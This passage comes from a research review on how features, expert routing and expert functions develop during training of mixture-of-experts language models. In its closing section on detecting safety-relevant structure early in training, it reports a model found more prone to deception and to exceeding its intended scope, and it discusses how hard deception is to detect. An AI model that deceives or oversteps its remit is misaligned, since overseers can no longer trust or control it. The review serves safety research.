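Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also found that features for particular categories of knowledge emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, reported that the appearance of new features was even more concentrated at the start of training. They trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features whose activations on the same tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold within the first 1% of training. Around 50 features in each model, which they call carriers,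 remained stable through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start.

The carriers resemble experts with stable routes. At step 1,000 they already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still close to random relative to their final ones. So the tokens that activate a carrier seem to settle before its effect on the rest of the model does. Part of this is due to selection, because Stecher and colleagues chose carriers whose activation patterns were stable.

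They also tested whether the carriers matter by replacing their activations with averages. In Pythia-160M, doing this to all 51 carriers raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for 49 similarly broad but less persistent features. The uncertainty ranges overlap, though the gap was clearer in Pythia-410M (0.52 against 0.14). Nearly all of the effect in Pythia-160M came from 19 carriers that were hard to label, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing only the 32 carriers with readable labels raised the loss by 0.001. A feature's persistence from early in training therefore doesn't indicate that researchers would want to study it.

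### Features the model uses

Training an autoencoder favours features that help to reconstruct activations, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured how far the goal of reconstructing activations diverges from that of preserving predictions. They studied seven dense models at eight checkpoints each, breaking activations down into components with four standard methods, such as singular value decomposition. They then chose which components to keep, put the reduced activations back into the model and compared its predictions with the original ones.

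When the goal was to reconstruct the activations, the selection kept the equivalent of 73% of the components. When the goal was to preserve the predictions, 6.6% was enough, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. This smaller set reproduced almost none of the variation in the activations. Its reconstruction error was 0.96, where 1 is the error from replacing every activation with the average.

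Bernas and colleagues scored one prediction per text, so some of the discarded components may matter for predicting later words. Even so, most of the features in a crosscoder's dictionary could represent variation that hardly affects the next word. The model's behaviour may not change when such a feature appears or disappears, so feature tracking needs interventions as much as expert tracking does.

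### Where to read features in an MoE model

Bayazit, Ge, Stecher, Bernas and their colleagues all studied dense models. In an MoE model, a researcher must also decide which activations to give the crosscoder. OLMoE offers several options at each layer:

| Activations | Numbers per token | What a crosscoder could follow | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running vector after the layer | 2,048 | everything the model has represented so far | does not show which part of the model wrote a feature |
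| Summed output of the experts | 2,048 | features the layer adds | mixes the outputs of eight experts |
| Hidden units of one expert | 1,024 | features inside that expert | available only for tokens routed there |

The running vector is closest to what researchers have used in dense models. But Reblitz-Richardson found that the output of OLMoE's expert layers varies little, so a crosscoder trained on the running vector could mostly learn features from other parts of the model.

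A fourth option uses the hidden units of all the experts together. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer whose hidden vector concatenates the experts' activations, each multiplied by its expert's routing weight. Multiplying by the routing weights can make a change in routing look like a change in the strength of a feature, but leaving them out counts a neuron in the eighth-ranked expert as much as one in the first.

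Features that several experts share are easiest to find in the summed output. If $d_i$ is a feature's decoder direction, scaled to length one, then

$$d_i \cdot \text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{route}} p_e \; d_i \cdot E_e(x)$$

so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each expert on the route adds along that direction. Repeating the calculation at each checkpoint would show whether the same experts keep writing the feature or whether it moves. Other features with overlapping directions also contribute to the total, so an expert's share is not always due to this feature alone.

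Data are also a constraint for crosscoders trained on single experts. An average OLMoE expert would receive 50 million of the 400 million tokens that Bayazit and colleagues used. Giving it 400 million would take 3.2 billion tokens of text, and experts that receive few tokens would need even more text. Early checkpoints of such experts may also be hard to interpret, because the experts have learned from fewer tokens than a dense layer has at the same step.

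Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on this last point. They trained small models on records of chess games and measured how well individual hidden units indicated the state of the board, such as whether a white knight stood on a given square. For each of 768 such facts, they took the F1 score of the unit that predicted it best, then averaged these scores. In an eight-layer model, the average kept rising after the validation loss had levelled off. They describe this model as GPT-style, and its configuration matches a dense model tested elsewhere in the study. The result shows that loss is a poor guide to when internal structure stops developing, at least in a small dense model of chess. It does not show whether the same happens inside experts.

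The team cites the rise as a reason to start its MoE models from the weights of a trained dense model, because each expert otherwise gets less training. Its own MoE design scored 0.398 on this measure when trained from scratch and 0.428 when started from dense weights. The gap was larger on a stricter test of reconstructing the whole board (0.657 against 0.840).

### Superposition inside experts

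If the features inside an expert overlapped less than those in a dense model, researchers would need a dictionary less. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea in toy models. The input is a list of numbers. Each number stands for one feature and is usually zero. Each expert compresses the list into a few dimensions and then tries to restore it.

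One study compared a dense model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions with MoE models that divide the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model packed the most features into each dimension, and the MoE models showed less superposition the more experts they had. A dense model overlaps features that seldom occur together, whereas an MoE model can send inputs with different features to different experts, where the features can't interfere. The dense model still reconstructed its inputs more accurately, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

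In further experiments on what individual experts represent, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models from ordinary random weights, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one and 152 represented more than one. When an expert represented exactly one feature cleanly, an input containing only that feature went to that expert 67% of the time on average. For experts with two clean features, the figure was 96%.

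These results give some support to treating experts as units, since routing and clean representation tended to occur together. But nearly half of the experts had no clean feature, so even in these toy models a researcher would often have to look for features inside the experts. The models also had no attention or text, and their clearest results on specialisation come from versions that select one expert per input. OLMoE adds the outputs of eight experts in the same 2,048 dimensions, so features from different experts can interfere again when the outputs are combined.

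Chaudhari and colleagues compared finished models trained on data whose features varied in rarity and importance. They report that MoE models lack the sharp phase changes seen in dense toy models. They did not look for transitions during training, so the finding could easily mislead a developmental researcher.

### What a dictionary can get wrong

Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points, or seeds, can learn different features even if they reconstruct the activations equally well. Bayazit and colleagues found that crosscoders trained with three different seeds reconstructed activations about equally well. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports the same for dictionaries of the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final activations into scores for each word. As the title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests, a group of features may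 span the same subspace in each run even when the individual directions differ. For example, two arrows at 0 and 90 degrees span the same plane as two at 45 and 135 degrees. Researchers could therefore track subspaces, or keep only the features that recur with several seeds.

The size of the dictionary also matters. A small dictionary may have one feature for plural nouns where a larger one has separate features for plural nouns that refer to people, objects and scientific terms. Each of these could emerge at a different time, so the answer to when the model learned plurals may depend on the dictionary.

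A joint dictionary can also hide the fact that a feature persists between checkpoints. Suppose a feature activates with strength $f$ on the same tokens at two checkpoints, where its decoder vectors have lengths $a$ and $b$. As a single shared feature, it adds $f(a+b)$ to the sparsity penalty. If the crosscoder instead learns two features, each present at only one checkpoint, they add the same amount, $fa + fb$. Only the limited size of the dictionary favours the shared feature. Ge and colleagues argue that this limit discourages splitting, and report that splitting was rare, though it did occur among highly active features.

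The penalty can also make an old feature look new. If a single feature contributes an amount $s$ to the true activations at some checkpoint whenever it is active, training sets the crosscoder's contribution $c$ to minimise $(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which gives $c = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, true contributions of 0.4 early and 1.4 late become 0 and 0.9. The relative decoder norm is then 1.0 instead of 0.78, and the feature seems to have been absent at the early checkpoint.

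Apparent continuity can be an artefact of the method too. Ge and colleagues initialised the decoders for all 32 checkpoints with the same matrix, which favours finding similar directions. This makes the sharp turn at step 1,000 more convincing, because it appeared despite that bias, but makes the later persistence of directions somewhat less convincing. More fundamentally, crosscoders can find shared features even in models that were trained separately, so a shared feature shows that two checkpoints represent the same property, but not necessarily that the earlier representation developed into the later one. Researchers could estimate how much this matters by pairing an early checkpoint with a late one from a different run.

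A crosscoder gives each feature one activation shared by all checkpoints, so it can't show a feature gradually coming to respond to different tokens. If a feature for "woman" broadened into one for singular nouns, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and another emerging. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint avoids this restriction, but the researcher then has to match features between autoencoders. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) offers a compromise. According to Stecher and colleagues, it uses a series of autoencoders, each starting from the weights of the one before. A feature keeps its index while its activation pattern can change, although starting from the old weights also favours continuity.

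*Learning to Read Out* found that the final checkpoint's dictionary failed on early checkpoints, and that 32 separate dictionaries needed far more active features than a joint one.

The compute a crosscoder needs grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints it covers. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor for a pair of checkpoints and 12 for a triplet. The 98,304-feature crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the model itself. For OLMoE's running vector, even a 16,384-feature crosscoder needs 67 million parameters per checkpoint, or about 16 billion for all the public checkpoints. Using only a few checkpoints takes less compute but risks missing a short transition.

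### Measuring a component without a dictionary

The local learning coefficient, one of the measures Timaeus uses to identify developmental stages, needs no dictionary. It describes how much the weights can change around their current values without raising the loss much. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V(\varepsilon)$ falls roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, and the exponent $\lambda$ (unrelated to the crosscoder's penalty) is the coefficient.

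For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the permitted range is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ wide, so the coefficient is 1/2. With loss $w^4$, the range is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ wide and the coefficient is 1/4. If the weight has no effect, the coefficient is zero. A lower coefficient therefore means a simpler model, one whose weights could change more without raising the loss much.

A researcher can restrict the measure to one expert by varying only that expert's weights and holding the others fixed. If the coefficient rose while routing stayed steady, that would suggest the expert was learning a more complex function, even if its load and importance hadn't changed. Steady routing matters because an expert that receives few tokens has little influence on the average loss, so it would look simple in any practical estimate.

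However, the coefficient does not identify which function the expert has acquired, and it could stay the same if one function replaced another of equal complexity. Ge and colleagues place the theory behind it among frameworks that explain training at a high level but not how particular abilities develop. The coefficient would be most useful for choosing where to train a crosscoder.

### One crosscoder per expert

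A researcher could combine stable routes with feature tracking by choosing an expert, selecting the data routed to it, and training a crosscoder on its hidden units at several checkpoints after lock-in. The researcher would use the expert's index to locate it at each checkpoint and the crosscoder to track how its features change.

Limiting the dictionary to one expert would make it smaller. A dictionary with 8,192 features for an expert's 1,024 hidden units needs about 17 million parameters per checkpoint, or 170 million for ten. Covering all 1,024 experts in OLMoE at ten checkpoints would take more than 170 billion, so the method suits a few experts chosen in advance, such as the one labeled as closing LaTeX brackets.

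The crosscoder needs activations for the same tokens at every checkpoint, so the researcher can use only tokens that the router sends to the expert each time. Even in OLMoE's best layers, comparing step 5,000 with the end of pretraining excludes about 40% of the tokens an average expert receives at step 5,000. Including checkpoints in between excludes more. The remaining tokens are probably the ones the router scores most clearly, which would make the expert look more stable than it is. The researcher could force the excluded tokens through the expert at every checkpoint and analyse them separately, but some of those activations would never occur in normal use.

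The vectors entering the expert will have changed too, so a new feature could come from the expert or from the layers before it. Passing vectors saved from one checkpoint through the expert's weights from another, as described earlier, would show which. Removing the feature from the expert's output at each checkpoint would then show when the feature began to affect predictions.

A crosscoder for one expert would record a feature that moves to another expert as having disappeared. The researcher would therefore also need a crosscoder on the layer's summed output. If the feature persists there but the calculation of each expert's share shows that a different expert now writes it, the feature has moved.

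The method also needs a control to test whether sorting tokens by route improves the features. The researcher could train a second crosscoder on the summed output for the expert's own tokens, and a third on the same output for equally many tokens drawn at random from the layer. If the second reconstructed its data no better than the third with the same number of active features, and found no more features that recur across seeds, sorting by route would have saved some computation without making the features easier to follow.

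## Whether a stable route shows what an expert computes

Sorting tokens by route would be more useful if the route also indicated what an expert does with them. Researchers could then follow part of a model's development from its routing records, which take much less compute to collect than a dictionary of features. Whether a route indicates what an expert does depends on what routers respond to and on how much the tokens an expert receives determine what it learns.

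### Routing by word

On the simplest account, the router responds mostly to which word the current token is. Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in OLMoE as vocabulary specialisation. For expert $e$ and word $v$, it is

$$\text{Specialisation}(e,v)=\frac{\text{occurrences of } v \text{ routed to } e}{\text{all occurrences of } v}$$

If the router sent 90 of 100 occurrences of "Friday" to expert 37, the score would be 0.9. A router that ignored the word would average 0.125, because it selects eight of 64 experts. This measure links expert 43 to place names and expert 37 to weekdays. Xue and colleagues made a stronger claim about OpenMoE, reporting that its router sent a word to mostly the same experts regardless of context.

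If early routing lock-in holds in general, routes can settle before the model has learned any grammar or facts. An expert might receive "Paris" at every checkpoint, but at first only promote words that often follow place names, and later supply the fact that Paris is in France. Because the route would be the same throughout, we could not use it to determine when the model learned the fact.

### The influence of earlier layers

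Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, measured how much routing depends on the token itself. The vector that reaches a router is the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all earlier attention and expert layers, rescaled by a normalisation step. An expert's score is the dot product of this vector with the expert's row of the router, $r_e$, so the score splits into one part for each component:

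$$r_e\cdot x \;=\; r_e\cdot x_{\text{token}} \;+\; \sum_{\ell} r_e\cdot x_{\text{attention},\,\ell} \;+\; \sum_{\ell} r_e\cdot x_{\text{experts},\,\ell}$$

A component that adds 2 to all 64 expert scores can't change which experts are selected, so the team measured a component's influence by how much its contributions vary across experts.

They applied this to four models, including OLMoE, using web text cut to 32 tokens per sample. In OLMoE, the token embedding had a strong influence in the first two layers, which then fell rapidly. From about layer 4 on, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually mattered most, and a few experts accounted for a large part of this. Removing the contribution of expert 9 in layer 1 from later routing scores changed the ranking of the selected experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than removing that of any other expert in layer 1.

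This is weaker evidence against routing by word than it seems, because the method counts only direct contributions. If the output of expert 9 depends mostly on which word the token is, the word still determines later routes indirectly, through that output. Samples of 32 tokens also contain little context that could affect routing.

A better test is to keep the word and change the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, did this with "apple" in everyday text and in code, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. They believe that OpenMoE looked insensitive to context because it had not trained long enough. If so, routes should depend more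 on context as training continues. Repeating the "apple" experiment on OLMoE's checkpoints would test this.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares the routes for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model has about 80 million parameters and 1,024 tiny experts per layer, and each layer routes a token three times in a row. The two uses had a quarter of their experts in common in the first two rounds and half in the third. The shared experts mostly handled function words such as "the". This is one pair of prompts in one small model, but it agrees with the "apple" result. Together these experiments show that context affects routes, at least beyond the first layers, but not how much of the routing in an average text depends on context.

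### What the router can't detect

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a more general account that covers both words and contexts. A router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix $R$, so for any two tokens

$$\lVert Rx - Rx' \rVert \le \lVert R \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores from the router, whatever made the vectors similar. The paper proves a tighter bound on how much these scores can differ and checks it on five models. On this view, specialisation comes from how the model arranges its vectors, and the router only divides up the space.

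The bound doesn't hold in reverse, since very different vectors can get the same scores. OLMoE's router has 64 rows and its vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so at least 1,984 dimensions (97%) have no effect on routing. Training could completely change what the model represents in those dimensions without moving a token to another expert, even though every neuron in the selected experts can respond to them.

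Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found a case in which the routes were almost uninformative. The deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, so anyone who compared only the prompts' routes would have concluded that the model treated the two texts alike. They then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by how often the model used them on a single handwritten paragraph. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but removing the other 20 experts did much more damage when the text also included answers. They suspect that the fixed opening of gpt-oss's answers causes this, and they found nothing comparable in a model without that format.

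Another experiment compared the experts that MoE models used on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts. Two solutions to different problems by the same writer shared at least as many. The routes seem to have depended on the writer's style at least as much as on the mathematics.

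Even when a route reflects meaning, one expert can stand for many meanings. *RouterInterp* (2026) identifies the features that best predict when the router selects each expert, then groups the similar ones. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. An expert's features were more closely related than an arbitrary collection would be, so experts have some theme. But a token that goes to the same expert at two checkpoints may go there for a different reason each time.

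### The meaning of a path

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that the sequence of experts over several layers has a clearer meaning than any single expert. They split each token's vector exactly into a control part, which lies in the directions that affect the router, and a content part, which can't affect it.

In six models, they trained classifiers to predict a token's top expert from each part:

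| Part of the vector | Top expert in this layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | about 99% | about 35% |
| Content | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The content part is the better guide to the next layer. The paper concludes that experts turn the current layer's content into the next layer's control signal. It also found that language, word identity and position are mostly in the content part in every layer. The control part carries these properties in the first and last layers, but they are almost absent from it in the middle layers. Routing by word therefore describes the middle of these networks poorly.

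They describe the control signal as rotating from layer to layer. Part of this rotation may come from each router having its own coordinates. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) aligns the control parts of all layers in a common frame and predicts each layer's state from the previous one. A single linear rule for all layers kept 79–90% of the predictive power of rules fitted to each layer separately. Comparing checkpoints requires the same caution, because if a router and its incoming vectors rotated together during training, the routes would stay the same even though every raw number had changed.

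Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, then grouped the tokens that took the same path through these experts. One group contained "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 500 colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced something or separated hours from minutes.

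Groups of tokens that share a path are coherent partly because there are so many possible paths. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion, so any two of ten million tokens that share a path must be very similar in the features the nine routers use. A more informative test compared groups based on the control part with groups based on the content part. Almost all the groups of both kinds were interpretable. Ten tokens from a content group were nearly always the same word, with 1.1 different tokens on average, while ten from a control group included 4.3. The control part therefore groups different words that play similar roles.

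Paths have the clearest meaning of the units, but they are a less promising reference point for following development. A routing change in any one layer breaks a path, so paths are the least likely to survive from one checkpoint to another. The path results also come from fully trained models, so they don't show whether a path that survives keeps its meaning.

### How router and expert weights grow together

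There is a reason to expect routes to reveal something about what is inside experts. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026), Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva show that a router and its experts receive closely related updates. The router computes $r_e \cdot x$, and a neuron in the expert computes $g_i \cdot x$ and $u_i \cdot x$. The derivative of a dot product with respect to one vector is the other vector, so a token routed to the expert gives

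$$\nabla_{r_e} L = \gamma\, x \qquad \nabla_{g_i} L = \delta_i\, x \qquad \nabla_{u_i} L = \epsilon_i\, x$$

The factors $\gamma$, $\delta_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ are single numbers that depend on the model's error. All three sets of weights therefore accumulate weighted sums of the same token vectors. The match is only approximate in practice because AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales each coordinate separately.

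By contrast, the gradient of the neuron's output vector $w_i$ is $p\,a_i$ times the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, so its direction depends on the prediction error instead of on $x$. The coupling thus links a route to what activates an expert's neurons, but not to what those neurons add to the layer's output.

Ahrac and colleagues looked for the coupling in real models using the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, higher router scores went with larger values of $g_i \cdot x$ and $u_i \cdot x$. Selected experts also had larger values than unselected ones in every layer of OLMoE. This difference was less consistent in the other two models, averaging close to zero for $g_i$ in DeepSeek and for $u_i$ in Qwen.

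They also removed the component of $x$ along $r_e$ from each selected expert's input, one layer at a time, with that layer's routes fixed. As a control, they did the same with 32 perpendicular directions taken from the expert's own weights. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control did. Experts therefore use the information that the router used to select them. It is seldom the most important information they receive, though, since removing at least one of the 32 control directions raised the loss more in all layers but one.

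The coupling weakens after peaking early in training. Across 11 OLMoE checkpoints, the correlation between router scores and the size of the responses to $g_i$ rose until step 20,000, or about 84 billion tokens. For $u_i$, the correlation was already near its peak at step 5,000. Both correlations then declined but stayed positive. Ahrac and colleagues saw the same early rise and partial decline in a smaller model they trained on 94 billion tokens.

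So the link between the router's scores and the experts' responses weakened while OLMoE's routes moved closer to their final form. We would expect this if experts kept learning distinctions among their tokens that the router doesn't make. The penalty for uneven expert use is another possible cause, because it updates every row of the router on every token, which makes the rows more alike. In a pair of otherwise matched models, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57–0.63 with the penalty and 0.13–0.32 without it. But the smaller model whose correlation declined had no penalty, so something else must contribute.

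A final experiment tested how much information about its experts a router needs. Ahrac and colleagues replaced each expert's row in the router with a running average of the vectors that had gone to that expert. Each new token went to the experts whose averages it most resembled, with a small adjustment to keep loads even. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 15.01 to 15.40, or 2.6%. The model did worst on rare words and on tokens that fell between experts. For most tokens, going where similar earlier tokens had gone was enough. A rule like this can settle and reinforce itself without any information about what the experts compute, which may largely explain why routing locks in early.

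### Removing experts from trained models

The knockout test of Jha and colleagues bears more directly on whether stable routing accompanies specialised experts. The test removes only one expert's contribution and measures the rise in loss. The router still selects that expert, and the other selected experts keep their usual weights. The median rise over all experts and layers was smaller in models trained with dropout, so Jha and colleagues concluded that dropout makes experts less specialised without affecting routing.

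Their evidence on routing is inconsistent, however. In the main text, they report that routes were less stable with dropout than without it when the data was repeated 64 times, but in the next sentence they treat dropout as having no effect. According to the caption of the corresponding appendix figure, routes became more stable as dropout increased.

If dropout made routes more stable and experts less specialised, then greater stability clearly doesn't always come with greater specialisation. If it made routes less stable and experts less specialised, the result would be compatible with one depending on the other. The safest conclusion is that the study doesn't establish that more stable routes make experts more specialised.

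The knockout results can also be interpreted another way. Dropout trains a model to work with parts of its activations missing, so a model trained with it may lose little performance when an expert is removed, even if no other expert does the same thing. The median effect over all experts could also be low even if a few highly specialised ones mattered a great deal.

In *Ban&Pick*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that received the most tokens on mathematical tasks and removed them one at a time. Three removals had large effects on the model's predictions, but most hardly changed them. How often the router used an expert on a subject was thus a poor guide to whether the model depended on that expert.

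### Routes fixed by design

Another way to test the link is to fix the routes in advance and see what the experts learn. *Grouter* showed that routes can be stable from the first step, but its router had learned to sort tokens. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak also tried routing without any learning. One model used hash routing, in which a fixed rule assigns tokens to experts by position, and another used a router with frozen random weights.

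The main part of the study compared five learned designs, which differ in how many times each layer routes a token and in how the rounds are combined. Over 15 runs, their perplexities all fell between 33.93 and 34.72, and the team concluded that these design choices don't determine how well the model predicts text. The fixed designs did slightly worse:

| Routing | Can routes change during training? | Perplexity |
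|---|---|---|
| Learned, standard linear router | yes | 32.76 |
| Learned, best of the five designs | yes | 33.93 |
| None (dense model with the same active computation) | – | 34.49 |
| Frozen random router | only if token vectors change | 35.03 |
| Hash routing | no | 36.04 |

Hash routing is the clearest case of a stable route that doesn't show what an expert computes, because its routes never change but contain no information about a token's meaning. A high stability score can't distinguish such a model from one whose router has learned to separate medicine from code. The frozen router is a less extreme case. Its weights are fixed, but its input vectors change as earlier layers learn, so tokens can still switch experts.

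Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that experts learn useful representations even without learned routing. However, their dense baseline did better than both fixed designs while using no more computation per token, which casts doubt on this conclusion. Each token in these models uses only 12 hidden units per layer, so the experts may have had too little influence for bad routing to do much harm. Each fixed design also had only one run. The results show that a small model can tolerate arbitrary routes, but not that its experts learned the same functions they would have learned with a trained router.

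The study tested whether functions recur by comparing models trained from two random starting points. It matched each expert in one model to the closest expert in the other, based on the 20 words that each expert's output promoted most. The best matches shared about five of the 20 words, while the experts' weights were no more similar than chance. The study reports this overlap in words as 500 times the random level, but that level is for a single random pair, and each match was the best of 1,024 candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the best of 1,024 random pairs would usually share one word. The overlap is therefore nearer five times chance, which still suggests that similar functions can develop from unrelated weights.

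### Experts that mature after their routes

Chen and colleagues use early lock-in to argue that routing doesn't keep up with what experts learn. While routes are still forming, the penalty for uneven use limits how many tokens even the most suitable expert can receive. The routes then settle at those levels. The experts keep learning for the rest of pretraining, and some become much more useful, but the router still selects them about as often as before.

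If this is right, forcing a model to use such experts more often should improve it. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, adding one frequently used expert in layer 1 to every token's route raised accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning by 1.81 percentage points, and adding three experts in different layers raised it from 71.67% to 74.39%. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was forced to use the mathematical expert with the largest knockout effect, it solved five of 24 problems that it had previously got wrong.

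These gains suggest that the router underuses some experts, but they are probably somewhat inflated. In the common-sense test, the team tried the three busiest experts in every layer and chose the best ones using the same benchmark on which it reported the gains. On the mathematical problems, a model that samples its answers may solve some on a second attempt anyway. More importantly, the experiments used finished models, and Chen and colleagues inferred the order of events from other researchers' saturation figures. Their results fit the idea that experts mature after their routes, but would also fit a router that was never good at choosing experts. Forcing the same expert at several OLMoE checkpoints and comparing the effects would separate these explanations.

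### Moving an expert between checkpoints

The most direct way to test whether an expert's function has lasted is to replace the expert in a later checkpoint with the one from the same slot in an early checkpoint. The later model keeps its own router, so the early expert receives the tokens that the later expert would have received. If the early expert already had the same function, the model should work almost as well as before.

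Some existing experiments come close to this. In their study of expert control, Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the output vector of an expert that promoted geographical words. The probability of such words fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts. The expert's position in routing space stayed the same, so the experiment also shows directly that an expert can receive the same tokens and do something else with them. Ahrac and colleagues note that other researchers have trained experts independently and then merged them into one MoE model, so moving experts between networks is feasible.

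A transplant needs a scale, because removing one expert of eight often makes little difference. Let $L_{\text{own}}$ be the later model's loss on the tokens routed to the expert, $L_{\text{removed}}$ the loss with the expert set to zero, and $L_{\text{early}}$ the loss with the early version in its place. The share of the expert's contribution that the early version recovers is

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{early}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{own}}}$$

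If the three losses were 2.50, 2.54 and 2.51, recovery would be $0.03/0.04 = 0.75$. A value of zero means that the early version is no better than removing the expert, and a negative value means that it is worse. The measure is unsuitable for experts whose removal barely changes the loss, because the denominator would be mostly noise.

Low recovery could have causes other than a change of function, so the test needs several controls:

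1. *Another expert.* The researcher should also insert a different expert from the same layer and checkpoint. If it recovers as much as the early version does, the test has detected only what all the experts in that layer have in common.
2. *Changed coordinates.* The model may represent the same information in different directions at the two checkpoints. A rotation fitted between their activations can correct for this. The researcher should fit it on tokens that go to other experts, so that the correction can't learn the missing function itself.
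3. *Later routes.* The transplant changes the vectors that later routers receive. Repeating the test with later routes held fixed would show how much of the damage comes from tokens going to the wrong experts further on.
4. *Tokens new to the expert.* The early version never learned from tokens that joined its route later. Scoring tokens that reach the expert at both checkpoints separately from the rest would show whether it fails on familiar inputs or only on new ones.

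All of this needs only OLMoE's public checkpoints and no further training. The reverse transplant, putting the late expert in the early model, would also show whether the early model could already use what the expert later learned.

The test could settle part of the disagreement about neurons. An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, so if two neurons exchange roles, their importance rankings change but the expert's function does not. Zhou and colleagues' measurements don't distinguish such an exchange from the learning of something new. A transplant would, because recovery would stay close to one after an exchange but fall if the expert now computed something else. If transplanting a single early expert recovered little but transplanting all 64 in the layer recovered most of their joint contribution, the function would have moved from one expert to another. For that comparison, the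 researcher should transplant the early router too, because the later router would send some tokens to the wrong early experts.

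## Detecting safety-relevant structure early in training

If an expert keeps its function through most of pretraining, finding that function early could help developers predict some of the finished model's behavior. They now learn about this behavior mostly by testing trained models. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

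An earlier warning is useful only if developers can act on it, and two studies suggest that they can. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when safety data, such as examples of refusals, enters the pretraining mix. The instruction-tuned models were safest with ordinary text generation when the data entered midway, but with a generation method called SafeBeam they were safest when it was included from the start. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), safety training during pretraining cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.89% to as little as 1.01%.

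However, developers could add such data to every run without looking inside the model. A detector is worth building only if it shows which runs need something more, or which parts of a model to watch.

### What to look for

Safety-relevant structure is any part of a network that affects whether the model behaves safely. It includes representations, such as a feature for "this request is harmful", and mechanisms that act on them, such as whatever makes the model refuse.

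*HARC* (2026) compares the directions for harmfulness and refusal in several dense models, and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the two diverge most in the late layers. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Since developers train most refusal behaviour into a model after pretraining, a detector used early in training is more likely to find the representation of harm than the mechanism of refusal.

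Deception is even harder to detect. To deceive, a model has to represent a statement as false and produce it anyway for some purpose. A classifier that separates true statements from false ones detects only the representation, which an honest model also needs.

### When it forms

In the first detailed study of this question, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 360 pretraining checkpoints of a dense model with seven billion parameters. They collected sentences with and without each of five properties, which they called reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness. For each property, they trained a new linear classifier on each of the model's 32 layers at each checkpoint. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

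Some of these classifiers detect less than their names suggest. The robustness classifier, for example, recognised sentences in which the team had randomly changed the case of 5% of the letters. This result shows that the model can detect unusual capitalisation, but not that its answers are unaffected by it.

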